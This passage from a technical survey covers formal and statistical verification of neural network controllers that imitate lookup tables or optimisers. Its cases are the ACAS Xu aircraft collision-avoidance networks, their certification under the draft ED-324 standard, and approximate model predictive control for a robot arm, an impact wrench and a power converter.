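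Some of the benchmark's ten properties do not hold even for the reference controller. Boniol and colleagues checked all ten on the certified tables. The first two, which the competition applies to every network, failed for three of the five possible previous advisories. A network that copied the tables perfectly would therefore fail part of the benchmark, and a network that passes may differ from the tables where they violate the properties.

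Early closed-loop proofs covered only parts of the problem. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their own simplified system, HorizontalCAS, avoids collisions when the drone flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Analysing its networks took 227 hours of processor time. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the ACAS Xu prototype at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting situations. The rest remained undecided because the collisions found there could be false alarms caused by over-approximation. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues checked ten encounters, each with only a little uncertainty about the starting position.

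### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, covered the full range of speeds and directions by starting from the collisions. Their search has five steps:

1. They divide all collision states into small sets. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 sets of positions, 11 of drone speeds, 12 of intruder speeds and 240 of headings. Each combination occurs with five previous commands and with the aircraft either staying at the same altitude or changing altitude relative to each other. This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.
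2. For each partition, they calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because for a fixed turn rate the motion is linear in the positions and velocities.
3. They round these earlier states to the grid and run the network at each grid point. If its output is not the command that led to the collision, the drone can't have come from there, and they discard the point.
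4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they have found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
5. They replay the encounter from that start without rounding. If the collision disappears, they make the grid finer and search again.

This search runs the network on a finite number of inputs and doesn't analyse its weights, so the network's size and type don't matter. It also produces no false alarms about the rounded system, and the replay shows whether a collision occurs in the original system too.

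Bak and Tran assumed that sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Collisions under these ideal conditions are stronger evidence that the system is unsafe, because a system that fails under them can't be safe under all real ones. But any proof of safety that relies on the same assumptions is weaker, since real intruders turn and real sensors are noisy.

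### The collisions

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed collisions in the original system. In one collision, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the drone flies at 114. For seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". Then the network outputs a series of right turns that take the drone into the intruder's path, and the two pass within 254 feet of each other. The published starting values imply that they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the drone had flown straight.

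The usual safety measure, the risk ratio, can miss such a case because it compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can prevent many collisions and still cause others.

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast drones. For drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they succeeded in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof has three limits:

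- It applies to the rounded system. An engineer could make it apply to the drone by building the same rounding into the software.
- It checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so the proof does not strictly cover the time between checks. Bak and Tran say that a standard extension would close this gap.
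- The speeds are close to the speed of sound, which few drones reach.

The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The collision was borderline because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, and the limit is 500 feet.

Bak and Tran also tested whether random simulation would have found the problem. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of the two altitude settings, choosing speeds and directions uniformly from the whole permitted range.

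| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in an unsafe random run (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest drone in a collision found by the search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

At a rate of 0.07 collisions per batch, about 93 out of 100 batches would contain none, so an engineer who ran only one batch would probably conclude that the system was safe in that setting. These figures are not collision rates for real air traffic, where a slow drone seldom meets an intruder flying at 1,000 feet per second. In the same-altitude runs, the slowest intruder in any collision found by random testing flew at 927.6 feet per second. The search found a collision in a much more ordinary encounter, between an intruder flying at 390 feet per second (about 430 kilometres per hour) and a drone flying at 111 feet per second (about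 120 kilometres per hour).

### Did the approximation cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran's results show that the compressed prototype allows some collisions, even under ideal conditions. They do not show whether the original table would have avoided these collisions, because Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters on it, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison. The compressed system is unsafe, as the paper's title says, but the compression may not be the cause.

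There are also good reasons to suspect the table. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, it led to more near collisions than the large network, although sensor noise may account for some of them. Its design minimises an expected cost that includes a penalty for unnecessary alerts, so it allows a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer encountered this trade-off with HorizontalCAS. Their proof failed when they allowed the aircraft to deviate slightly from the assumed turn rates. They solved the problem by lowering the penalty for alerts, recomputing the table and training new networks on it, so they changed the reference controller as well as the approximation.

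The collisions suggest different causes. In one, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network outputs a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. A table with the same range could not have started the turn earlier, though it might have selected a stronger one.

The collision with the slower intruder looks more like a fault of the network. Late in that encounter, the intruder's direction relative to the drone passes from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Both angles describe the same direction, so a table computed from the aircraft's motion should contain the same values for both. But the network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of the range, and nothing forces its outputs to match. Bak and Tran consider this jump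 a likely cause of the collision.

Replaying each encounter on the table would settle the question. The backward search needs only the command at each grid point, so it could also run on the table and show whether the reference controller is safe under the same assumptions. The right table may be hard to obtain. Boniol and colleagues had the certified tables but checked only single decisions. Those tables probably differ from the one used in training, so a replay on them would not fully isolate the approximation error.

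No new closed-loop result for the 45 networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Recent work still analyzes single evaluations of the networks. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a random input violates one of the ten properties. Other researchers remove the approximation error at the grid points. Christensen and colleagues use a fallback table for simplified versions of the system, and Boniol and colleagues compress the certified tables exactly. Both methods reproduce the original table's decisions, including any that lead to a collision.

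## A fallback table for the places where the network is wrong, and the assurance case built on it

An engineer who can't make a network agree with a table everywhere can find where the two disagree and keep the table for those situations. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed such a controller for ACAS Xu and wrote an assurance case for it in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They use the standardised tables' decisions as the requirement because aviation authorities already recognise those tables. They aim to show that the new controller does what the approved one does, which is easier to prove than the absence of collisions. They consider the ten benchmark properties from the Reluplex work too weak for certification, partly because these have no explicit link to the collision avoidance standard.

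### The hybrid controller

The controller consists of neural networks, a safety net and a check module. The safety net contains the parts of the tables that cover regions where a network might disagree with them. Once a second, the check module determines whether the current state lies in one of these regions. If it does, the safety net selects the advisory; otherwise, a network does.

Engineers find the regions before the flight, in four steps:

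1. They cut the input space into boxes along the grid of the table. If the speeds are fixed, a box is a small range of distances, directions and headings between neighbouring grid values.
2. For each box, they collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They try to prove that at every point of the box, the network's advisory is one of these.
4. If the proof fails, they add the box to the safety net.

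In 87 per cent of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory. If that advisory is a strong left turn, for example, the proof must show that the network's cost for a strong left turn is lower than its other four costs throughout the box. The condition therefore applies to the advisory, not to the error in the costs.

In the other 13 per cent, the table's advisory changes somewhere inside the box, and the network may output any of the corner advisories at any point. If some corners have a strong left turn and others a strong right turn, the network may turn left where the table, which uses the nearest grid point, would turn right. Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs are exactly the same as the table's, but the proof guarantees this only for boxes whose corners agree. The looser condition is reasonable because the point where the table switches depends on how coarse its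 grid is, but it also applies to the boxes where the table switches between left and right.

An inconclusive proof doesn't make this design less safe. If a verification tool can't decide whether a box is safe, the engineer can add the box to the safety net, which then uses some more memory.

### Why the tables are hard to learn

The cost functions have two steep steps. When the intruder comes closer than about 5,000 feet, costs rise quickly from 0 to 15,000. If the previous advisory was a turn, the cost of "clear of conflict" is 4,000 higher in part of the range. A small network smooths each step into a gradual slope, where its costs can be wrong by thousands. At very short distances, the costs of the different advisories are nearly equal, so a much smaller error can change which one is lowest.

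Both difficulties occur where the advisory matters most. Above 10,000 feet, 95 per cent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave this advisory would be right almost every time. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 per cent are "clear of conflict", while 38 per cent are strong left turns and 36 per cent are strong right turns.

Damour and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the whole table. Machine learning engineers normally avoid this, because a network can memorise its training data and then fail on new cases. But the table is the complete requirement, so the researchers encouraged memorisation. Networks that predicted the five costs did better than networks that predicted the advisory directly. The researchers suspect this is because the regions where the advisory is the same have square edges, which small networks fit poorly. They selected two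 shapes for the rest of the work, one with six hidden layers of 50 nodes, like the prototype, and one with four hidden layers that shrink from 128 nodes to 16.

### How many boxes fail

For the proofs, Damour and colleagues fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second, the intruder's at 414, and the time to loss of vertical separation at zero. This left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast tool that over-approximates the network's outputs, processed them all in about 15 minutes. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 63 hours to work on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided for the prototype network, and 48 and 56 hours for the retrained ones. Most of the hard boxes were in regions where the table requires a turn.

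The safety net took up 974 kB for the prototype network and about 4 kB for each retrained network. Each box takes 24 bytes, because it is stored as two opposite corners with three four-byte coordinates each. The prototype therefore failed in roughly 40,600 boxes, or 13 per cent, and each retrained network failed in about 170, or less than 0.1 per cent. The 24 bytes store only the box's position, so its advisories need a little more memory.

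Later figures from the same research community are much less favourable. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, cites Damour and colleagues. It gives results for the same number of boxes and for a second case in which the speeds also vary. The names of the last three networks seem to refer to different training methods.

| Network | Proved at fixed speeds | Time | Proved at all speeds | Time |
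|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 254,670 (84%) | 5 days | no result | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 286,023 (94%) | 17 hours | 34.35 million (93.4%) | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 272,212 (90%) | 32 hours | no result | over a month |
| "Deellip" | 280,000 (92%) | 26 minutes | 34.17 million (92.9%) | 3 days |

The prototype leaves about 49,300 boxes unproved, similar to the 40,600 in 2021. But the best of the other networks leaves almost 18,000, about a hundred times as many as the retrained networks of 2021. The slides do not explain the difference, which may be due to changes in the networks, the tables or the criterion. An assurance case should not rely on the figure of 4 kB until somebody has reproduced it, although even 18,000 boxes would need only about 430 kB.

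Memory becomes a problem when the speeds vary. The tables have 12 values for each speed, which form 11 intervals, so there are 121 times as many boxes, or 36.8 million. The best network leaves 2.4 million of them unproved. Each box now has five coordinates and takes 40 bytes, so the safety net needs about 97 MB. That is close to the 120 MB limit that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen had set for the whole system, and it doesn't include the boxes for other values of the time to loss of vertical separation.

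### The assurance case

The assurance case has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the guidance for developing aircraft systems. Its notation has claims, evidence, reasoning, defeaters and "backing", which is the justification for trusting a piece of reasoning. Damour and colleagues describe three parts in detail.

The first part argues that the requirements are right, dividing them into functional and performance requirements. The functional argument takes the tables as the reference for correct behaviour, so the networks and the safety net must each reproduce the tables' decisions, and the check module must choose correctly between them. The box condition expresses this requirement for the networks in a form that a solver can check.

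The claim in the second part, on robustness, is that the engineers have identified every situation where the network could give a wrong advisory and have dealt with each one. The evidence is the list of failed boxes, which is complete because the proofs cover all the others, and the mitigation is the switch to the safety net. In most assurance cases for neural networks, engineers can only estimate from tests how often the network fails, but here they know where it might fail, at least for the speeds they have checked.

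The third part asks whether the system is suitable for its purpose. Since the authorities have accepted the tables, one could argue that a correct copy needs no further validation. Damour and colleagues raise a defeater against this argument, which is that standardised data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity, because engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements as they can with ordinary code. They respond with simulations that compare the network-based design with the original tables in many encounters. The simulations can reveal differences in behaviour over a whole encounter, such as the network switching between advisories more often. But they are weak evidence that the tables themselves are safe, since a collision that occurs with both designs would not count as a difference.

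In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) turned the approach into reusable argument patterns based on the draft of a new aviation standard. They warn that parts of the argument may have to change once the standard is final.

### Fixed speeds, shared faults and the switch

Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that they are the worst case "most of the time", since the decisions are similar if an aircraft flies more slowly. This observation is about the tables and doesn't show that the network, which is the part in doubt, also makes similar decisions at lower speeds. One of the collisions that Bak and Tran found with the prototype networks involved a drone at 111 feet per second and an intruder at 390, both slower than the fixed speeds. In another, the intruder flew at 1,100 feet per second, too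 fast for the argument about slower aircraft to apply. The evidence therefore supports a claim about one pair of speeds, and extending it to the permitted range requires the proofs for all 36.8 million boxes.

The hybrid controller inherits any faults in the tables, including their violations of some benchmark properties. This may be acceptable for certification, because the authorities have already approved the tables, faults included. An assurance case based on equivalence can claim that the new controller is about as safe as the old one, but it needs other evidence to show that either is safe enough.

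The design also depends on the check module, which is ordinary software that engineers can develop under existing standards. If it misses a failed box, perhaps because of a rounding error at the edge, the network acts in a region where nobody has proved anything about it. The module also checks only the state of the encounter, not the network's output, so a memory fault that corrupts a weight during flight would go unnoticed in all the boxes that passed. Catching such a fault would take a runtime monitor that checks the advisory itself. That monitor would need the right advisory for every box, which is the information the network was supposed to replace.

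### The same decisions without a network

Much of a table's size comes from the costs, which the aircraft uses only to choose the advisory with the lowest one. At fixed speeds the grid has about as many points as boxes, so a list of the best advisory at each point, at one byte each, would need about 0.3 MB. This is less than a third of the size of the safety net for the prototype network. For all speeds, the list would need about 45 MB, less than half of the 97 MB estimated above. Engineers could store the safety net more compactly, for example with one bit per box to mark the failures, but the comparison raises the question of whether the network is worth using.

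Boniol and colleagues drop the costs and compress the advisories with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests the input bits one at a time, following a branch for each answer until it reaches the result, and stores identical parts only once. The order of the tests affects the number of nodes. For the function "(x and y) or (y and z)", a diagram that tests x, y and z in that order needs four nodes. Testing y first reduces this to three, because the result is false whenever y is false, and otherwise the diagram only has to test x and then z.

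For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues encode each state as 30 bits, with neighbouring grid values differing by only one bit. The table usually gives the same advisory for neighbouring states, so large parts of the diagram are identical and merge. The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

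The compression preserves the advisories exactly. Boniol and colleagues build one diagram for each advisory and check that every state belongs to exactly one of them. They then generate about 1.5 million lines of C code and compare its output with every entry of the original table. This exhaustive test is possible because each table has only about 90 million states. For a state between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point, as it does with the original tables.

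| | Memory per table | Average time per decision (desktop) | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Networks with safety net | at least 65 MB | not measured | not measured |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs |

The five diagrams together take up about 12 MB, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without costs would need about 94 MB, so leaving out the costs reduces the size by a factor of ten, and using the diagram reduces it by a further factor of 34 to 52. The 65 MB figure comes from a thesis by Clavière and applies to a case with one input fixed.

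On four small embedded boards, the diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the network took 72 to 514. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took more than 2.18 microseconds, though it used over 70 per cent of the chip's block memory. The network's times are somewhat doubtful because its shortest time on the desktop was 0.009 microseconds, too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications in one evaluation. Some of the timed calls probably did not run the whole network. The difference in speed hardly matters for a system that makes one decision per second, and is less important than memory and ease of proof.

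A decision diagram makes proofs simple. An engineer writes the forbidden situations as a second diagram, combines the two, and checks whether any state remains. The property can also relate two inputs, which is awkward for tools that work on boxes. For example, Boniol and colleagues proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough behind the drone and flying no faster than it.

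However, the diagrams work for only one intruder. With several, ACAS Xu combines the costs of the advisories for each intruder, and the diagrams no longer contain costs. Boniol and colleagues estimate that including them would take about 15 additional bits and make the diagrams much larger. A network does output costs, but the box condition concerns only which advisory has the lowest cost. A network can meet it in every box with badly wrong costs, and combining those costs could produce a wrong advisory. The published proofs for the hybrid controller therefore don't cover several intruders either.

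For a single intruder, the exact diagrams make the network unnecessary. They are small enough for the aircraft, fast enough and identical to the approved tables, so they need no safety net or argument about approximation error. They depend on a finite table whose entries form large regular regions. With 40 grid values for each of ten inputs, a table would have about 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to compute. A network can still be useful when the reference controller is an optimiser with many inputs, or when the exact numerical output matters.

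### ED-324 and the step from the trained to the implemented network

Damour and colleagues had no standard to follow for the network itself, because existing aviation standards assume that engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards organisations EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has been writing a standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gives a target date of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases and one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

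The standard's first issue will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples before flight and do not change in operation. It also excludes the two highest of aviation's assurance levels, A and B, on a scale that runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A fault that turns a drone into the path of another aircraft would probably fall under A or B. If so, the first issue would not apply to the ACAS Xu networks, even though researchers have used them for years to try out the standard's ideas.

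ED-324 describes development as a W, two V-shaped cycles in sequence. Engineers design, train and verify the model in the first cycle, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again in the second. The W comes from a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental requirement that every performance guarantee from the development environment still hold on the aircraft.

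A document called the machine learning model description connects the two cycles. It must unambiguously define every operation in the network and how the operations fit together, so that programmers can implement the model without knowing the training software. The implementation must then preserve the model's "semantics". In the strictest reading, the aircraft's computer must exactly reproduce the training software's results. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes the draft's aim this way.

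Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a less strict reading, in which the implementation preserves the semantics if it still meets every requirement that the trained model met. Suppose the output may differ from the correct value by at most 0.10, and the trained model's largest error is 0.07. The implementation may then differ from the trained model by up to 0.03. If the trained model's largest error is already 0.10, the implementation has to match the model exactly.

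Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail for the model description. The lowest gives only the mathematics. The next adds the number format, for example 32-bit floating point. The third adds the order of all additions and multiplications, because rounding makes the result depend on that order. The highest also specifies how the processor carries out these operations, and at this level the two models agree to the last bit. More detail reduces the difference between the two models but takes more work.

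Their method measures the largest difference between the two models only over a set of test samples, whereas proofs such as those of Damour and colleagues need the box condition to hold at every point of a box. To carry the proof over to the aircraft, an engineer could build a margin into it. If the network's lowest cost is always more than 2δ below the others in a box, and the implementation changes each cost by at most δ, the advisory stays the same. Boxes without this margin would go into the safety net. The engineer would still need a proof that the bound δ holds for all inputs.

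Industry is already working towards the draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes the development of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, from the requirements to tests on typical avionics hardware. The developers changed the network's structure to limit its internal values, proved its robustness by tracking ranges of values through the layers, and consider the result a good starting point for certification under ED-324.

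The authorities have not yet committed to the standard. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA worries mainly about whether the standard will be ready in time for new European rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects more fundamentally that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished product. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes with a small network. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for this function, which is at level D and leaves the decision to the pilot.

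EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

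## A robot arm whose optimiser was replaced by a network

When a robot arm follows a moving target, its controller solves a new optimisation problem for each state. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate an optimiser of this kind on a KUKA LBR4+ arm. They designed the optimiser to tolerate disturbances and reserved part of that tolerance for the network's error, so that a proof about the optimiser would also cover any network whose error stayed within that limit. The network made the controller about 200 times faster and worked well on the arm, but its error exceeded the limit in about a tenth of the states they tested.

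### Model predictive control and why it is slow

At every step, a model predictive controller plans a sequence of N commands and applies only the first. It uses a model of the plant to predict the states each sequence would produce, and searches for the sequence that minimises an objective, such as distance from a target plus effort, while keeping every state and command within the limits.

The plan must also end in a terminal set, a region around a resting state where a simple control law can safely hold the robot. This ensures that the optimiser's next problem has a solution if the robot moves as predicted, because the rest of the old plan, followed by the simple law, is still valid.

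The arm's state consists of the angles and speeds of its four joints, and the command is four accelerations. The joints may turn at up to 2.3 radians per second and accelerate at up to 8 radians per second squared, and the hand must avoid obstacles. If the target is out of reach, the optimiser chooses the closest safe resting position.

Solving this problem took so long that Nubert and colleagues ran the optimiser only every 400 milliseconds. Each solution applied to the following interval, so the arm took 400 to 800 milliseconds to respond to a new target. At full speed, a joint turns 53 degrees in 400 milliseconds.

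Computing all the solutions in advance works only for small problems. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the best command is a piecewise linear function of the state, and a program can store the pieces in a table. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, did this for masses connected by springs. One system needed 2,235 pieces, and adding a second control input raised the number to 9,161. For four other systems, they stopped the computation after an hour. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, conclude that a network is often the only practical way to run such controllers in real time, but add that it loses the optimiser's guarantees unless engineers take measures to preserve them.

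### Setting aside part of the tolerance

A robust model predictive controller plans movements that keep some distance from every limit, so the robot stays within them even if it does not move exactly as predicted. To find how much distance the arm needed, Nubert and colleagues compared its real movements with the model's predictions. Over one step, no angle or speed differed from its prediction by more than 0.06 (in radians or radians per second). They designed the controller to tolerate deviations of up to 0.1, because 0.06 was only the largest they had observed.

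A network adds a second source of deviation. Let a be the next state that the model predicts for the optimiser's command, b the one it predicts for the network's command, and c the state that the arm really reaches. The distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. The first part comes from the network and the second from the model, so

tolerance left for the network = total tolerance − model mismatch

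For example, a total tolerance of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.06 would leave 0.04 for the network's approximation error. If the error stays within this limit in every state that the optimiser can handle, the optimiser's proof of safety and stability also holds for the network.

This criterion measures how much the error changes the next state, so an error in a command matters little if it hardly moves the arm. Nubert and colleagues extended a method by Hertneck and colleagues, which limited the error in the command itself and did not include model mismatch.

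### How an error in one command spreads

A larger tolerance allows a less accurate network, but it also makes the optimiser more cautious, because errors accumulate over the planned steps. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use two Lipschitz constants to calculate the accumulated deviation. A Lipschitz constant limits how strongly a function's output reacts to a change in its input. Here the output is the next state, and the input is the command for L_u and the current state for L.

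Suppose two copies of the plant start in the same state and follow the same plan, but each command to the second copy is off by up to ε. The deviation builds up as in the rocket-landing bound by Habeeb and colleagues: each step multiplies the existing deviation by at most L and adds up to L_u·ε. Their growth factor also included the controller's reaction to the deviation, whereas here both copies follow a fixed plan. After n steps, the deviation is at most

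(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)·L_u·ε = (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)·L_u·ε

if L is not 1. With L_u·ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| L | Bound after 50 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 2.09 | 26.1 |

The optimiser must subtract this deviation from the permitted range at each planned step. Alsmeier and colleagues simulate a drone that moves only up and down, with L = 1.05 and a tolerated thrust error of 3 newtons, or 5 per cent of the thrust range. By the end of a 30-step plan, the permitted range is 31 per cent smaller for altitude and 37 per cent smaller for speed. A much longer plan would leave no permitted states.

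Nubert and colleagues avoided this growth by adding a feedback law that corrects the arm's motion 1,000 times a second. With this law, deviations shrink from step to step, as in the first row of the table, and the distance the arm must keep from its limits levels off as the plan gets longer.

### What the arm did

With an optimiser in control, the arm made thousands of runs and never came close to hitting an obstacle. The network imitated a different optimiser, so these runs are not evidence about the network. The imitated optimiser computed a command every 40 milliseconds. To make the task easier to learn, Nubert and colleagues removed the external obstacles and kept only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself.

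The network has 11 inputs, eight for the state and three for the target position. It has 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on about 50 million solutions. One evaluation takes about 1 millisecond, so the arm responds to a new target within 40 milliseconds.

Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in their experiments with the network, although the arm sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to the strong feedback law, which amplified measurement noise, so a more accurate network would probably not have prevented it.

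The validation was less successful, because the proof requires the network to meet the criterion at every point along a movement, and in simulation it did so at only about 90 per cent of the sampled points. If failures were independent, a movement of 20 steps (0.8 seconds) would meet the criterion throughout with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Failures probably cluster in difficult regions, so the share of fully valid movements may be higher. Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that 90 per cent is too low for a high-probability guarantee and leave the problem to future work. They mention 99 per cent confidence in a success rate of 98 per cent only to illustrate the method.

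An assurance case could therefore cite the experiments as test results, but it could not claim that the optimiser's proof covers the network. The results also do not show that the network is unsafe, because the criterion is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

### Estimating the success rate from simulated runs

Nubert and colleagues wanted to use a statistical method from Hertneck and colleagues. It treats each simulated run as one trial, which succeeds if the network stays within its tolerance at every step. The method requires independent trials, and single time steps aren't independent because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

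By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the success rate measured over n independent trials exceeds the true rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For 99 per cent confidence and a margin of one percentage point, exp(−2n·0.01²) must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(100)/0.0002, or about 23,000 trials. Hertneck and colleagues use a version that limits errors in both directions and needs about 26,500 trials.

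They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. The network stayed within its tolerance in 99.87 per cent of 34,980 runs. Allowing 0.87 points for sampling error, they could conclude with 99 per cent confidence that it stays within tolerance in at least 99 per cent of runs. The procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on an ordinary computer.

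The procedure adds runs until the result passes, but Hoeffding's inequality strictly applies only when the number of runs is fixed in advance. This is probably harmless here, because the inequality gives a much lower limit than necessary when success rates are close to 100 per cent. An exact calculation with the same numbers, about 45 failures in 34,980 runs, gives a lower limit of about 99.8 per cent.

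Rare failures are a more serious problem. An arm that makes one movement a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift, and with a success rate of 99 per cent, about five of them could fall outside the tolerance. To show with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, an engineer would need about 4.6 million runs without a failure.

The result also applies only when starting states are distributed as they were in the trials. Hertneck and colleagues chose them uniformly from the permitted range. If a machine often starts in a corner of that range where the failures lie, it will fail much more often than it did in the trials.

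A statistical test can also compare closed-loop behaviour instead of commands. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a car's lane-keeping system takes about as long to settle with a network as with an optimiser. Sufficiently large networks passed, but a small one could fail. Such a test can accept a network whose commands differ from the optimiser's in harmless ways, but it covers only the property it measures.

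### An impact wrench with a good score and a wrong model

In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) used the same statistical method and tested their network on a real machine. In an impact wrench, a motor turns a hammer that strikes an anvil up to 40 times a second. The controller sets the motor's torque every millisecond so that the hammer strikes squarely and does not rebound to the end of its groove, which would cause harmful vibration. The optimiser took 116 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer, while the network took 0.24 milliseconds.

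In simulation, the network stayed within 2 per cent of the optimiser's output for the whole run in 97.99 per cent of 35,000 runs. With 99 per cent confidence, the true proportion is at least 97.1 per cent, just above the 97 per cent that the researchers required. This figure measures how reliably the network imitates the optimiser, but it does not directly measure how often the hammer stays within its movement limit, because the researchers had not designed the optimiser to tolerate a 2 per cent error, and the optimiser treats that limit as a soft constraint, which it may violate at a penalty.

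On the real wrench, the spring between the hammer and the motor shaft should have been twisted by 0.2 radians at each impact, but the twist settled at about 0.16 radians. In simulation, the same network had kept the twist close to 0.2, and in successful runs its average torque error was below 0.1 per cent. Benazet and colleagues think the plant model was slightly wrong, even though they had corrected it with measurements from the machine. More simulated runs would not have revealed such an error, because the simulation used the same model as the optimiser.

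The hardware test provides little evidence about safety because the resistance was moderate. Even the old speed controller, which had repeatedly violated the hammer's limit in simulation, stayed within it during the test.

### Computing the worst error exactly

For some controllers, a solver can use mixed-integer optimisation to find the largest error over all states, which removes the need for random trials. Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems where some variables can take any value in a range and others only whole numbers.

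A ReLU node needs one variable that is either 0 or 1. Suppose the node's input z lies between −1 and 2, and its output is y. Four constraints describe the node exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2β, y ≤ z + (1 − β)

When β is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z, and when β is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. Similar constraints can describe the optimiser if the plant is linear and the cost quadratic, with one variable like β for each limit to record whether the best plan reaches it. The solver then searches for the state where the two commands differ most, excluding many combinations of zeros and ones at once. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) notes that the solver can find the true global maximum this way.

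Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this to a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The command is the fraction of time a switch is on, from 0 to 1. They designed a robust optimiser that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in this command and trained a network with 100 hidden nodes on only 5,000 examples. The network's largest error was 0.073, so the optimiser's guarantee holds for the network in every state the optimiser can handle.

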